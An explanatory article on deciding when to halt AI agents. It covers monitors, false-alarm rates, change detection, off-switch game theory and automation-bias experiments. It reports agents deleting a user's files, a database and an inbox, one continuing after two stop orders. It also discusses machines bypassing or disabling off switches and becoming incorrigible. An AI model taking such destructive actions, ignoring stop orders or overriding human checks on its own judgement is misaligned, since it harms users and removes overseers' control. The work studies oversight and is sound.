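# Human and machine judgement in deciding when to halt an AI system

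## What it means to halt an AI system, and who can give the signal

Halting an AI system means interrupting it, or one of its actions, while it runs, either temporarily or permanently. A person can make the decision unaided, a machine can make it alone, or a machine can warn a person, who then decides. Choosing among these arrangements has been a practical problem since about 2024, when companies began releasing large numbers of AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. These systems work faster than people can read, and they occasionally do damage. The people in charge of them may act too late, or may leave the decision to a machine that gets it wrong.

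In July 2026 Matt Shumer, an investor in AI companies, was using an OpenAI system to run a clean-up task on his Mac. Part of the system got a folder name wrong and issued a command to delete his home directory, which holds a Mac user's files. Shumer stopped the process, but most of the files were already gone, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* explained that the command erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Probably no automated check was running. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote, in a statement reprinted by Willison (2026), that such deletions mostly happened where users had given the system full access and had not turned on automatic review.

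If a check had put a warning on Shumer's screen as the deletion began, he would have had a few seconds to decide whether to stop it. He had asked for a clean-up, so he expected some deletion, and the warning might have been mistaken. But stopping unnecessarily would have taken only a little time, while he would have lost the files if he had read the command properly first.

### Agents, monitors and approval prompts

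The system on Shumer's computer was an AI agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty widely used products, also require an agent to pursue a broad goal over several steps, cope with vague instructions and work with little oversight. They grade agents by the role left to the user, on a scale from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer has to notice trouble before stepping in, whereas an operator is already making the decisions when it starts.

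Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond what its user asked for or authorised. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an independent evaluator of AI systems, uses the word more narrowly, for steps that an agent knowingly took outside its scope. Sottiaux described the file deletions as honest mistakes, so they would count as overreach only in the broader sense. The difference hardly matters to someone who has to halt the agent, because the files are lost just as quickly either way.

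A monitor is a program, often a second AI model, that reads what an agent is doing or is about to do and flags what looks harmful. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it misses. In practice, a monitor that misses fewer harmful actions will usually also flag more harmless ones.

An approval prompt lets a person decide whether a command may run. Under its original settings, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, showed one for every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users accept nearly all such prompts, and in August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

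### What a halt stops, and what it cannot undo

The smallest halt blocks one action. Claude Code's automated check inspects a risky command before it runs. If the check blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program). The agent tried to delete copies on a remote server, though the user may only have meant the ones on the local machine. A block like this leaves nothing to repair, and if it was wrong, the user can still authorise the action.

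Pausing a session stops the agent's work on a task but keeps its place so that it can resume. The main drawback is lost time, but a pause does not by itself stop commands the agent has already sent to other machines. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have wrecked other people's training runs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Had they gone out, a person who paused the agent a minute later would also have had to stop them across the cluster.

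Withdrawing a model takes it away from a whole group of users. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model it was trying out internally after the model took unwanted actions. The company then built new safeguards and restored limited access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). A company can reverse a withdrawal too, but in the meantime everyone loses the model, including those for whom it was working well. On some business platforms, Staufer and colleagues found, the only options were to stop all agents at once or take down the whole deployment.

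The last method is to cut the power or the network connection. This is easy for servers in one place. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. He called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". The owner can switch the servers on again, though work in memory will be lost and some operations may be left half done. Mark Nitzberg, of a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could run only as long as they received an authorised "keep-alive" message every minute, so they would stop without needing a shutdown command. A bill before the US Congress would require developers to keep a way to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

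People can reverse every one of these halts by running the system again, but this does not undo the harm done before the halt. Shumer could have restarted his agent at once without recovering any of the lost files.

### Who can give the signal

The user is the obvious candidate, being closest to the work and knowing best what the instruction meant. But stop authority, the recognised power to order a halt, is separate from the technical ability to carry one out. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, had full authority over an agent that began deleting her personal email in February 2026. She ordered it to stop twice, in different words, but it continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes there, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reported. Of the thirty products in the *Agent Index*, which describes the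 market at the end of 2025, twenty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented way even though they ran on their own. The survey relied on public documents and did not test the products, so some may have a stop control that their documents don't mention.

An organisation can also name a trusted operator in advance, a trained person whom others rely on to order a halt. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers from law, psychology and computer science, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that someone has to deliberately assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. This point has some legal weight now that the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

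An automated monitor can give the signal, and so can the agent itself, by pausing to ask. Claude Code often pauses this way, but seldom as an emergency measure. In the records that Anthropic examined, it most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches, and about one in nine of its pauses sought approval or confirmation before an action. An agent's own pauses depend on some sign of doubt, and there may have been no such sign in a case like Shumer's, where the agent got the name of a folder wrong.

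### Machine-only, confirm-first and stop-first

Machine-assisted judgement covers any halting decision in which a monitor, or the supervised system itself, supplies the signal or part of the decision. When the signal comes from a monitor, humans and machines can divide the work in three basic ways, which differ mainly in what happens while a decision is pending.

| Arrangement | What the monitor does | What the agent does meanwhile | If no person responds |
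|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-only stop | Halts the agent or blocks the action | Stays halted, or tries something else | The halt stands |
| Confirm-first | Raises an alarm | Runs on until a person confirms the halt | The agent carries on |
| Stop-first | Pauses the agent and calls a person | Waits until a person lets it resume | The agent stays paused |

Under confirm-first, Shumer's files keep disappearing while he reads the warning. Stop-first halts the deletion while he reads, and he loses a minute if the deletion was correct.

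Real products mix these approaches. Claude Code's check is machine-only for single actions, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks for human input. If no one is available, it ends the process. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents is stop-first. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Pure confirm-first is harder to find. The nearest example is an earlier OpenAI scheme in which a monitor graded each interaction within thirty minutes of its completion and alerted safety staff to the suspicious ones, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. Because the agent had already finished, an alert could start an investigation but could not prevent harm from that interaction.

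An approval prompt works like stop-first without a monitor. It halts the agent at every action of a certain type, whether or not the action is suspicious, so the people who have to respond get worn out.

### Delay and deference

A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that was causing or about to cause harm. A false stop is the halting of a system that was behaving acceptably. Under time pressure, human oversight tends to fail in two ways, either of which can lead to a missed stop.

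One problem is delay, when the person judges correctly but too late. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point after which a halt no longer prevents the harm. It can be very short. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that an agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms. The founder was watching the agent at the time and could do nothing about it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*.

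The other is deference, which means accepting another's judgement instead of forming one's own. The two are connected, since the quickest way to decide within a few seconds is to adopt someone else's decision. But it matters whose judgement the person accepts, and discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish between the possibilities.

A person may defer to the agent they are supervising because it seems to know what it is doing and has given a reason. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from Claude Code's automated check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. The check evaluates only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

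The person may instead defer to the monitor. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its lack of an alarm, against other available evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two forms of it in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the automation raised no alarm. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction from the automation. When the monitor is an alarm on an AI agent, errors of omission lead to missed stops and errors of commission lead to false stops.

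Even without a machine to defer to, a person may fail to halt an AI system because they assume someone else will. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system for hiring, they found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing it and that each might leave the job to the other. Making it clear which of them must act might solve this problem, but a better monitor would not.

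Deferring to a monitor is sensible in the kinds of cases where it is right more often than a hurried person. The goal is calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual reliability. Over-reliance means trusting the system more than its record supports, and unwarranted distrust means trusting it less. Kahn and colleagues include a naval case in which a bias against the automation caused the harm.

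Calibration is difficult partly because reliability changes with the task. Yue's trust in her agent was justified on a small test inbox, where it had worked well. Her real inbox was so large that the system had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction not to act without permission, as she explained in a post that Willison (2026) reprinted. Monitors add a further complication, because their alarms and their silence can deserve different amounts of trust. A monitor that rarely flags harmless actions may still miss many harmful ones.

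### Where the time goes

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, in which a person collects cues until there is enough evidence to justify acting, and intervention, in which the person acts. They list three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The list works well as a timetable, although they do not present it as one.

The information first has to be available, and a log that updates every thirty seconds is too slow when there are only nine seconds to act. The person then has to notice the cue, which may be one line among hundreds on a screen they glance at between other tasks. Then they have to interpret it, which would probably take most of the time in a case like Shumer's. When he sees a line reporting a deletion, he has to read the path, recall his instruction and weigh the consequences of being wrong to decide whether it is the deletion he asked for. A monitor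 helps a great deal with detection but less with interpretation, because a flag shows that something looks bad but not what he meant.

Intervention begins only after that. The person must be able to intervene, which for Gaube and colleagues includes authority, skill, an understanding of the situation and willingness. Vermeer doubts that companies in particular would be willing, because shutting a system down weakens their competitive position and disrupts their operations. Intervention must also be possible at that moment, from where the person is. Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided to intervene within minutes, but lost the rest of her time getting to the right computer.

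A halt prevents the harm only if these delays add up to less than the time budget. Under confirm-first, all of them count against the budget. Under stop-first, only the monitor's detection and the pause count, because the agent is already paused during the slow part, when a person works out what the action meant. The person can still mistakenly let a harmful action resume, and every false alarm now interrupts work that was going well.

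## Theory: weighing delay, false stops and missed stops

Stop-first saves time but interrupts good work, and confirm-first does the opposite. Whether to use one of them or leave the person out altogether depends on how often the monitor is wrong, how fast the harm grows and how well the person judges. Most of the theory for this choice is older than AI agents and comes from the psychology of perception and factory quality control.

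### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory is about deciding whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. In the simplest case, a monitor reduces everything it reads about an action to one score, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. Harmful actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. An agent deleting a folder its user wants to keep can look exactly like one deleting a folder its user wants gone. So the monitor needs a threshold, which psychologists call a criterion, above which it raises an alarm.

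This gives four possible outcomes, which *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on how people's attention fades during long watches, calls hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. If every alarm halts the system, a miss is a missed stop and a false alarm is a false stop. Lowering the threshold reduces missed stops but increases false ones. To reduce both, the designer has to make the scores overlap less, for example by showing the monitor what the user asked for. A monitor that misses less than another may therefore just have a lower threshold, without being any better at distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones.

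In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured a steep trade-off between false stops and missed stops. One AI agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and another agent pressed it for up to twenty rounds to reveal the secret. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scored each of the first agent's steps before the agent wrote anything. With a threshold that flagged 5% of steps in harmless control sessions, the probe detected 31 of 38 leaks. But halting on any flag would also have stopped 59% of the sessions in which the agent never gave in. At a threshold strict enough to stop only about one in twenty of those sessions, the probe detected 10 of the 38 leaks. Even that result is probably optimistic, because Raghav chose the strict threshold using the test sessions. Raghav suggests using two thresholds,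 a lenient one that sends a step to a reviewer and a strict one that halts the agent.

The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a dry day is a false alarm and cycling in the rain is a miss. Someone who hates getting wet should drive at the first sign of cloud, even if this means driving on many dry days.

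The corresponding rule for a halt is to stop when the expected harm prevented is greater than the expected loss from stopping needlessly. If q is the probability that the action is harmful, M the harm a halt would prevent and F the loss from a false stop, halting is justified when q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently when q > F / (F + M). When M is thirty times F, halting is justified if q is above about 3%.

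F is not always small. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that anyone may press the stop button beside an escalator and that pressing it without cause can injure the riders. Missing a stop can be far worse. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator, and more than twenty minutes went by before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later.

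### Rare harm and false alarms

A monitor can have low error rates and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, which are the rates Anthropic has reported for Claude Code's automated check. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are harmful and the monitor flags 830 of them. It also flags 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless actions, which is 3,996. So only 830 of its 4,826 alarms are genuine, or about 17%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the share of harmful actions it misses.)

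The calculation depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common harm is. With the same monitor, about 68% of alarms are genuine if 1 action in 100 is harmful, and about 2% are genuine if 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

Published tests of monitors usually hide this effect because they include a much higher share of harmful cases than real use would. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of test cases. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rare. One detector ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it would have raised about twelve false alerts for every true one. If they had hijacked 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts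 would have been genuine.

The share of alerts that are genuine also depends on the kind of harmless activity. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all of a kind chosen to be hard to classify. A company whose agents routinely delete files and change permissions should probably expect a share closer to 3.9%.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of its detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the runs it was tested on had failed. It warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates, and recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were false. True and false alarms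 often had similar scores, so a reviewer could not safely check only the highest-scoring ones.

False alarms also add up over a session. A false-positive rate of 0.4% means an average of one false alarm for every 250 harmless actions. If the errors are independent, a session of 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines false-alarm risk over a whole sequence, as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. Assuming independence somewhat overstates the risk. In Raghav's experiment, sessions in which the agent held out typically had 23 scored steps. With a 5% false-positive rate per step, independent errors would have flagged 69% of these sessions, but the actual figure was 59% because the flags tended to fall in the same sessions.

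A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If a missed stop is thirty times as bad as a false one, halting is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 3%. An alarm that raises that probability from 0.1% to 17% is well above this threshold. A person who finds that four out of five alarms are false may still conclude that the monitor is broken, which would be a mistake if the harm is large enough.

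### Waiting for more evidence

So far the monitor has judged one action from a single observation. In practice it can often wait for the agent's next step, which makes the decision more accurate but leaves less of the time budget. The theory of quickest detection covers this choice for a system that works normally until some unknown moment and then changes. The aim is to find the rule that detects the change soonest for a given rate of false alarms.

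Walter Shewhart's control charts, an early method from factory quality control, judged each measurement by itself and ignored the ones before it. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain, this can take unacceptably long to pick up a small change. In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed keeping a running total instead. Page's rule, known as CUSUM for "cumulative sum", gives every observation a score, which is positive if the observation is more typical of a system in trouble and negative if it is more typical of a healthy one. The rule adds each score to the total, but never lets the total fall below zero:

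W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + s(n)), with an alarm as soon as W(n) ≥ b

W(n) is the total after n observations, b is the threshold, and s(n) is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the latest observation would be if the system were in trouble and how likely it would be if the system were healthy. Without the floor at zero, an agent that had behaved well for a thousand steps would have a total so far below zero that it could misbehave for a long time before the total recovered.

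Suppose deletions outside the working folder make up 1% of a healthy agent's actions and 20% of the actions of an agent that has gone wrong. Each such deletion adds 3.0 to the total, the natural logarithm of 20%/1%, and every other action subtracts about 0.2. With a threshold of 5, one deletion raises no alarm, and about fourteen ordinary actions bring the total back almost to zero. Two deletions raise an alarm if at most four ordinary actions separate them. The rule therefore detects clusters of deletions, but it never stops the first one.

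Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the trade-off between delay and false alarms on a stream of random numbers whose average shifts at the 500th sample, by too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 samples. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it gave a false alarm at sample 112 on the same data. This was a single run and may have been lucky. Veeravalli and Banerjee tried a different rule on a shift of the same size and needed about 500 samples to detect it.

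Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become rare, no rule with the same false-alarm rate as CUSUM has an appreciably shorter worst-case delay, and George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly ln(1/α) / D, where α is the rate of false alarms per observation and D is the average amount of evidence that each observation provides after the change. Going from one false alarm per thousand steps to one per million therefore only doubles the delay, but halving the delay from there by tolerating more false alarms means accepting a thousand times as many. Doubling the evidence in each observation, for instance by letting the monitor read the agent's commands in full rather than a summary, would also halve the delay, without adding false alarms.

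These results assume that someone knows the statistical patterns of healthy and unhealthy behaviour before the monitor starts. That is plausible for a machine tool but less so for an AI agent, which can go wrong in many ways. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, avoided part of this problem by training monitors only on healthy runs and using CUSUM to add up how surprising each later step was. The advantage over a simpler monitor with no memory grew from 9 percentage points when the agent took three steps or fewer after the failure began to 40 points when it took nine or more. In a collection of failures recorded by other researchers, 61% ended within three steps of their start, and neither kind of monitor caught anything in that group.

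Dubey's monitors also did badly when moved to a new agent. A monitor that had learned what was normal for one model did no better than chance on another and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, though it worked well once Dubey recalibrated it.

Adding up evidence suits problems that build gradually, such as an agent drifting away from its task or repeating itself in a loop. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. If the first harmful command does all the damage, the monitor has to judge that command alone, before it runs. Shewhart's simpler rule is best for this because, as Xie and colleagues note, it gives the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it happens, for a given rate of false alarms.

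### What each arrangement costs

We can now compare machine-only, confirm-first and stop-first using the base rate, the delay and the two kinds of error. Suppose the monitor described above has just raised an alarm, which has a 17% chance of being genuine. If the alarm is genuine, the harm grows by r units a second and stops growing by itself after 600 seconds, perhaps because nothing is left to delete. The monitor can halt the agent after 1 second. A person needs another 60 seconds to decide, wrongly dismisses 20% of true alarms and wrongly upholds 10% of false ones. A false stop does 20 units of harm, and pausing an agent that was doing nothing wrong does 2.

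Under a machine-only stop, a true alarm costs one second of harm and a false alarm costs a false stop:

0.17 × r + 0.83 × 20

Under confirm-first, the harm runs for 61 seconds if the person upholds a true alarm and for the full 600 if the person dismisses it. A false alarm costs something only when the person upholds it:

0.17 × (0.8 × 61r + 0.2 × 600r) + 0.83 × 0.1 × 20

Under stop-first, the harm lasts one second if the person upholds a true alarm. If the person dismisses it, the agent resumes and the harm still reaches its full 600 seconds. Every false alarm costs a pause, and the person turns one in ten of them into a false stop:

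0.17 × (0.8 × r + 0.2 × 600r) + 0.83 × (2 + 0.1 × 20)

| Growth of harm (units a second) | Machine-only | Confirm-first | Stop-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.6 | **4.5** | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.0 | **13.6** |
| 1 | **16.8** | 30.4 | 23.9 |
| 5 | **17.5** | 145.1 | 106.0 |

*Expected cost per alarm, with the lowest in each row in bold.*

Confirm-first has the lowest loss when r is below about 0.20, stop-first from there to about 0.65, and machine-only above that. This is because slower harm leaves more time for a person to decide. At r = 1, most of confirm-first's loss of 30.4 comes from true alarms that the person dismisses, which account for 20.4. The 60-second wait and the second before it account for 8.3, and upheld false alarms for the remaining 1.7. Even if the person decided instantly, the total would fall only to about 22, which is still more than the loss from a machine-only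 stop.

A cautious person who upholds every alarm adds only delay. The loss under confirm-first is then 27.0, because the person makes the same false stops as the machine and makes the true stops a minute later.

All these numbers are invented except the monitor's error rates, and the ranking depends heavily on some of them. The most important is the 600 seconds. If the harm ended after 120 seconds, dismissing a true alarm would allow a fifth as much damage, and at r = 1 stop-first would have the lowest loss at 7.5, against 14.0 for confirm-first and 16.8 for machine-only. The person's rate of wrong dismissals matters almost as much. Stop-first beats machine-only at r = 1 if the person dismisses fewer than about 13% of true alarms instead of the assumed 20%. That may be achievable, because under stop-first the harm does not grow while the person thinks, so a careful five-minute review adds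 little loss compared with a hurried one unless the paused work is urgent.

Which policy has the lowest loss depends partly on the loss from a false stop. At r = 1, stop-first is best if that loss is more than about 29 units. If it is only 2, which may be realistic when the monitor blocks a single command and the agent finds another way, machine-only is best for any r above about 0.05. The base rate can also change the ranking. If only 1 action in 10,000 were harmful, the loss per alarm at r = 1 would be 5.4 for confirm-first, 6.4 for stop-first and 19.6 for machine-only, because nearly every automatic halt would be a mistake.

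In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. Depending on the screen design, the volunteers approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe actions, refused between 8% and 14% of safe ones, and took a median of 16 to 39 seconds. The assumed person is therefore slower and more accurate than these volunteers. With the error rates from the best design, stop-first would cost about 28.8 at r = 1. This is only a rough check, because approving a proposed action is not quite the same task as responding to an alarm.

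The comparison leaves out harmful actions for which the monitor raises no alarm, because they cause the same loss under all three arrangements. A million actions would include 170 of them, and at r = 1 each would run for its full 600 seconds, for a total loss of 102,000 units. Under a machine-only stop, the losses from all 4,826 alarms would total about 81,000 units. An organisation that concentrates on how to handle alarms may therefore be neglecting the larger part of its losses.

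### Combining two judges

Under both confirm-first and stop-first, the person can only uphold or overrule the monitor's alarms. A lasting halt requires the monitor to raise an alarm and the person to uphold it. With the rates above, this happens for about 66% of harmful actions (83% × 80%), so adding the person doubles missed stops from 17% to 34%. The benefit is far fewer false stops.

Letting either the person or the monitor halt the system has the opposite effect. Suppose a person watching without help would miss 40% of harmful actions. If the person's misses are independent of the monitor's, both would miss only 17% × 40%, or 6.8%, of harmful actions. Adding a mediocre observer therefore cuts missed stops by more than half compared with the monitor alone. False stops increase because either can cause one. If the person wrongly halted 1% of harmless actions, the combined rate would be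 about 1.4%, compared with 0.4% for the monitor alone.

The figure of 6.8% depends on the person actually watching. Someone who relies on the monitor and looks up only when it sounds will miss everything it misses, so the combined rate goes back to 17%, the same as with nobody there. This is the error of omission that Kahn and colleagues describe, and it can raise the rate of missed stops this much even with a fairly good monitor.

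Shared blind spots have a similar effect, even when the person does not defer to the monitor. The size of the effect depends on how often the person misses the harmful actions that the monitor missed. If the person misses 40% of them, the same rate as for harmful actions in general, both miss 6.8% of all harmful actions. If the person misses 70% of them, both miss 11.9%. A rate well above 40% seems likely when the person and the monitor read the same log, because both will tend to miss an action that looks innocent there.

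A monitor may therefore be best paired with one that catches the failures it misses, even if another is more accurate overall. Dubey compared a statistical monitor with a second AI model that acted as a judge. On one set of failures, the judge caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which corrupted material had entered its context. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases, and each method was useful mainly for catching failures the other missed.

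Requiring both to agree before halting would eliminate almost all false stops in the example, but it would let through about half of the harmful actions. Raghav tested this by halting an agent only when the probe and a text-reading detector both flagged a step, with thresholds set to stop about one harmless session in twenty. The best pairing caught 9 of 38 leaks, while the probe alone caught 10. At such strict thresholds the text detector missed most leaks, so requiring its agreement meant missing some that the probe had caught.

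### When the machine chooses whether to ask

In all of these calculations, the monitor and the person decide what happens to the agent. But an agent can also pause and ask, or go ahead without asking, and a sufficiently capable one might disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot is considering an action and can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is.

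Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, for an expected value of 6. The robot should wait, even though it believes the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

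If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e. This equals the value of acting at once when e is 0.4, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the human. The threshold matches the probability that the action is bad because the possible gain and loss are equal. Under that condition, a machine that leans towards acting should let the person decide as long as the person is wrong less often than the machine's own best guess. A machine that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time, and a machine that is completely certain should wait only for someone who never errs.

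Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They conclude that designers have to get the machine's uncertainty right, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use.

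The game's mathematical model of human error rather generously assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. A person with only a few seconds to read a command may well err when a great deal is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed this assumption and worked out what the machine would do for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examined several other kinds of imperfect human and found that, in each case, the machine would leave its off switch alone only if it was uncertain.

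The original game also has no penalty for waiting, so it is a poor model of an emergency. If delay reduced the value of waiting by 2 units in the example, to 4 − 10e, the robot would stop asking once the human erred more than 20% of the time instead of 40%. If time pressure both makes waiting more harmful and makes people less accurate, each effect weakens the case for asking.

A deeper limitation is that the human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

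| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The code then runs in only two of the four equally likely cases, those worth −1 and +5, so the expected value is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

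The two can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code then gains 3 or loses 1, and new code runs only on version 2.0, where it gains 5. The expected value rises to 7/4.

So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, partly because the person can learn something from whether it asks. A person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the question that the code is new.

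Common-sense remedies can make the assistant ask less often. In another version of the example, Garber and colleagues let the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit. This raised the expected value from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asked less often. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is again an optimal policy. A short message may not be enough, and in some games allowing one more possible message makes the assistant ask less. A person who sees only a bare command in an approval prompt is like the person in the example who knows the version but not the code. A prompt that explained everything would fix this in theory, but reading it would take time, which the game does not count.

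Later models come closer to everyday supervision. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or check. The Off-Switch Game is the special case in which the human always checks and can only permit the action or shut the machine down. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), each side also knows things the other does not. A software agent that has read a whole codebase may know of ways to break it that its supervisor cannot see, while the supervisor has a better understanding of what the work is for.

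The main objection to this approach is that the machine has to estimate how often the human errs, and the estimate may be wrong. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose the human errs 10% of the time but the machine estimates 45%. It acts at once and gets 2 on average, when waiting would have been worth 5. Overconfidence about the action causes the same mistake. If the machine puts the chance of a good outcome at 95% when it is really 60%, it will act without waiting for this human, even though the human is right 90% of the time and acting at once is right only 60% of the time.

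Ryan Carey developed the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which examines the cooperative framework behind the Off-Switch Game. If a machine starts with a wrong model of what people value, further evidence may never correct the model, and the machine can keep overriding people while its model implies that this serves them. Carey's worked cases all involve one programming mistake, a reversed sign in the machine's representation of its goal, but Carey argues that many other mistakes would have similar effects. A machine could test its model by checking how well it predicts people's instructions, but this would help only if the checking mechanism worked correctly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also treats deference as fragile, since either an irrational human or an overconfident machine weakens it.

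The game is still useful for showing when a well-calibrated machine should check with a person. It gives less reason to make a halt depend on the machine's own estimate, because the machine that most needs halting may be the one whose estimate is wrong. An off switch that works regardless of that estimate avoids this problem, but it allows some false stops when the machine is right and the person is wrong.

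## Laboratory experiments on alarms, automated advice and time pressure

The comparison above assumed a person who dismissed one true alarm in five, upheld one false alarm in ten and took a minute to decide. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how real people behave in similar situations, at first with simulated cockpits and more recently with medical images, faces and puzzles. In most of these experiments, participants have nothing to halt, but they still have to decide quickly whether a machine's advice is right.

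### When the aid is silent or wrong

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a landmark. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, and said that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

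Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it missed, while students without it failed to respond to only 3% of the same events. Students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

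The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, because it was usually right.

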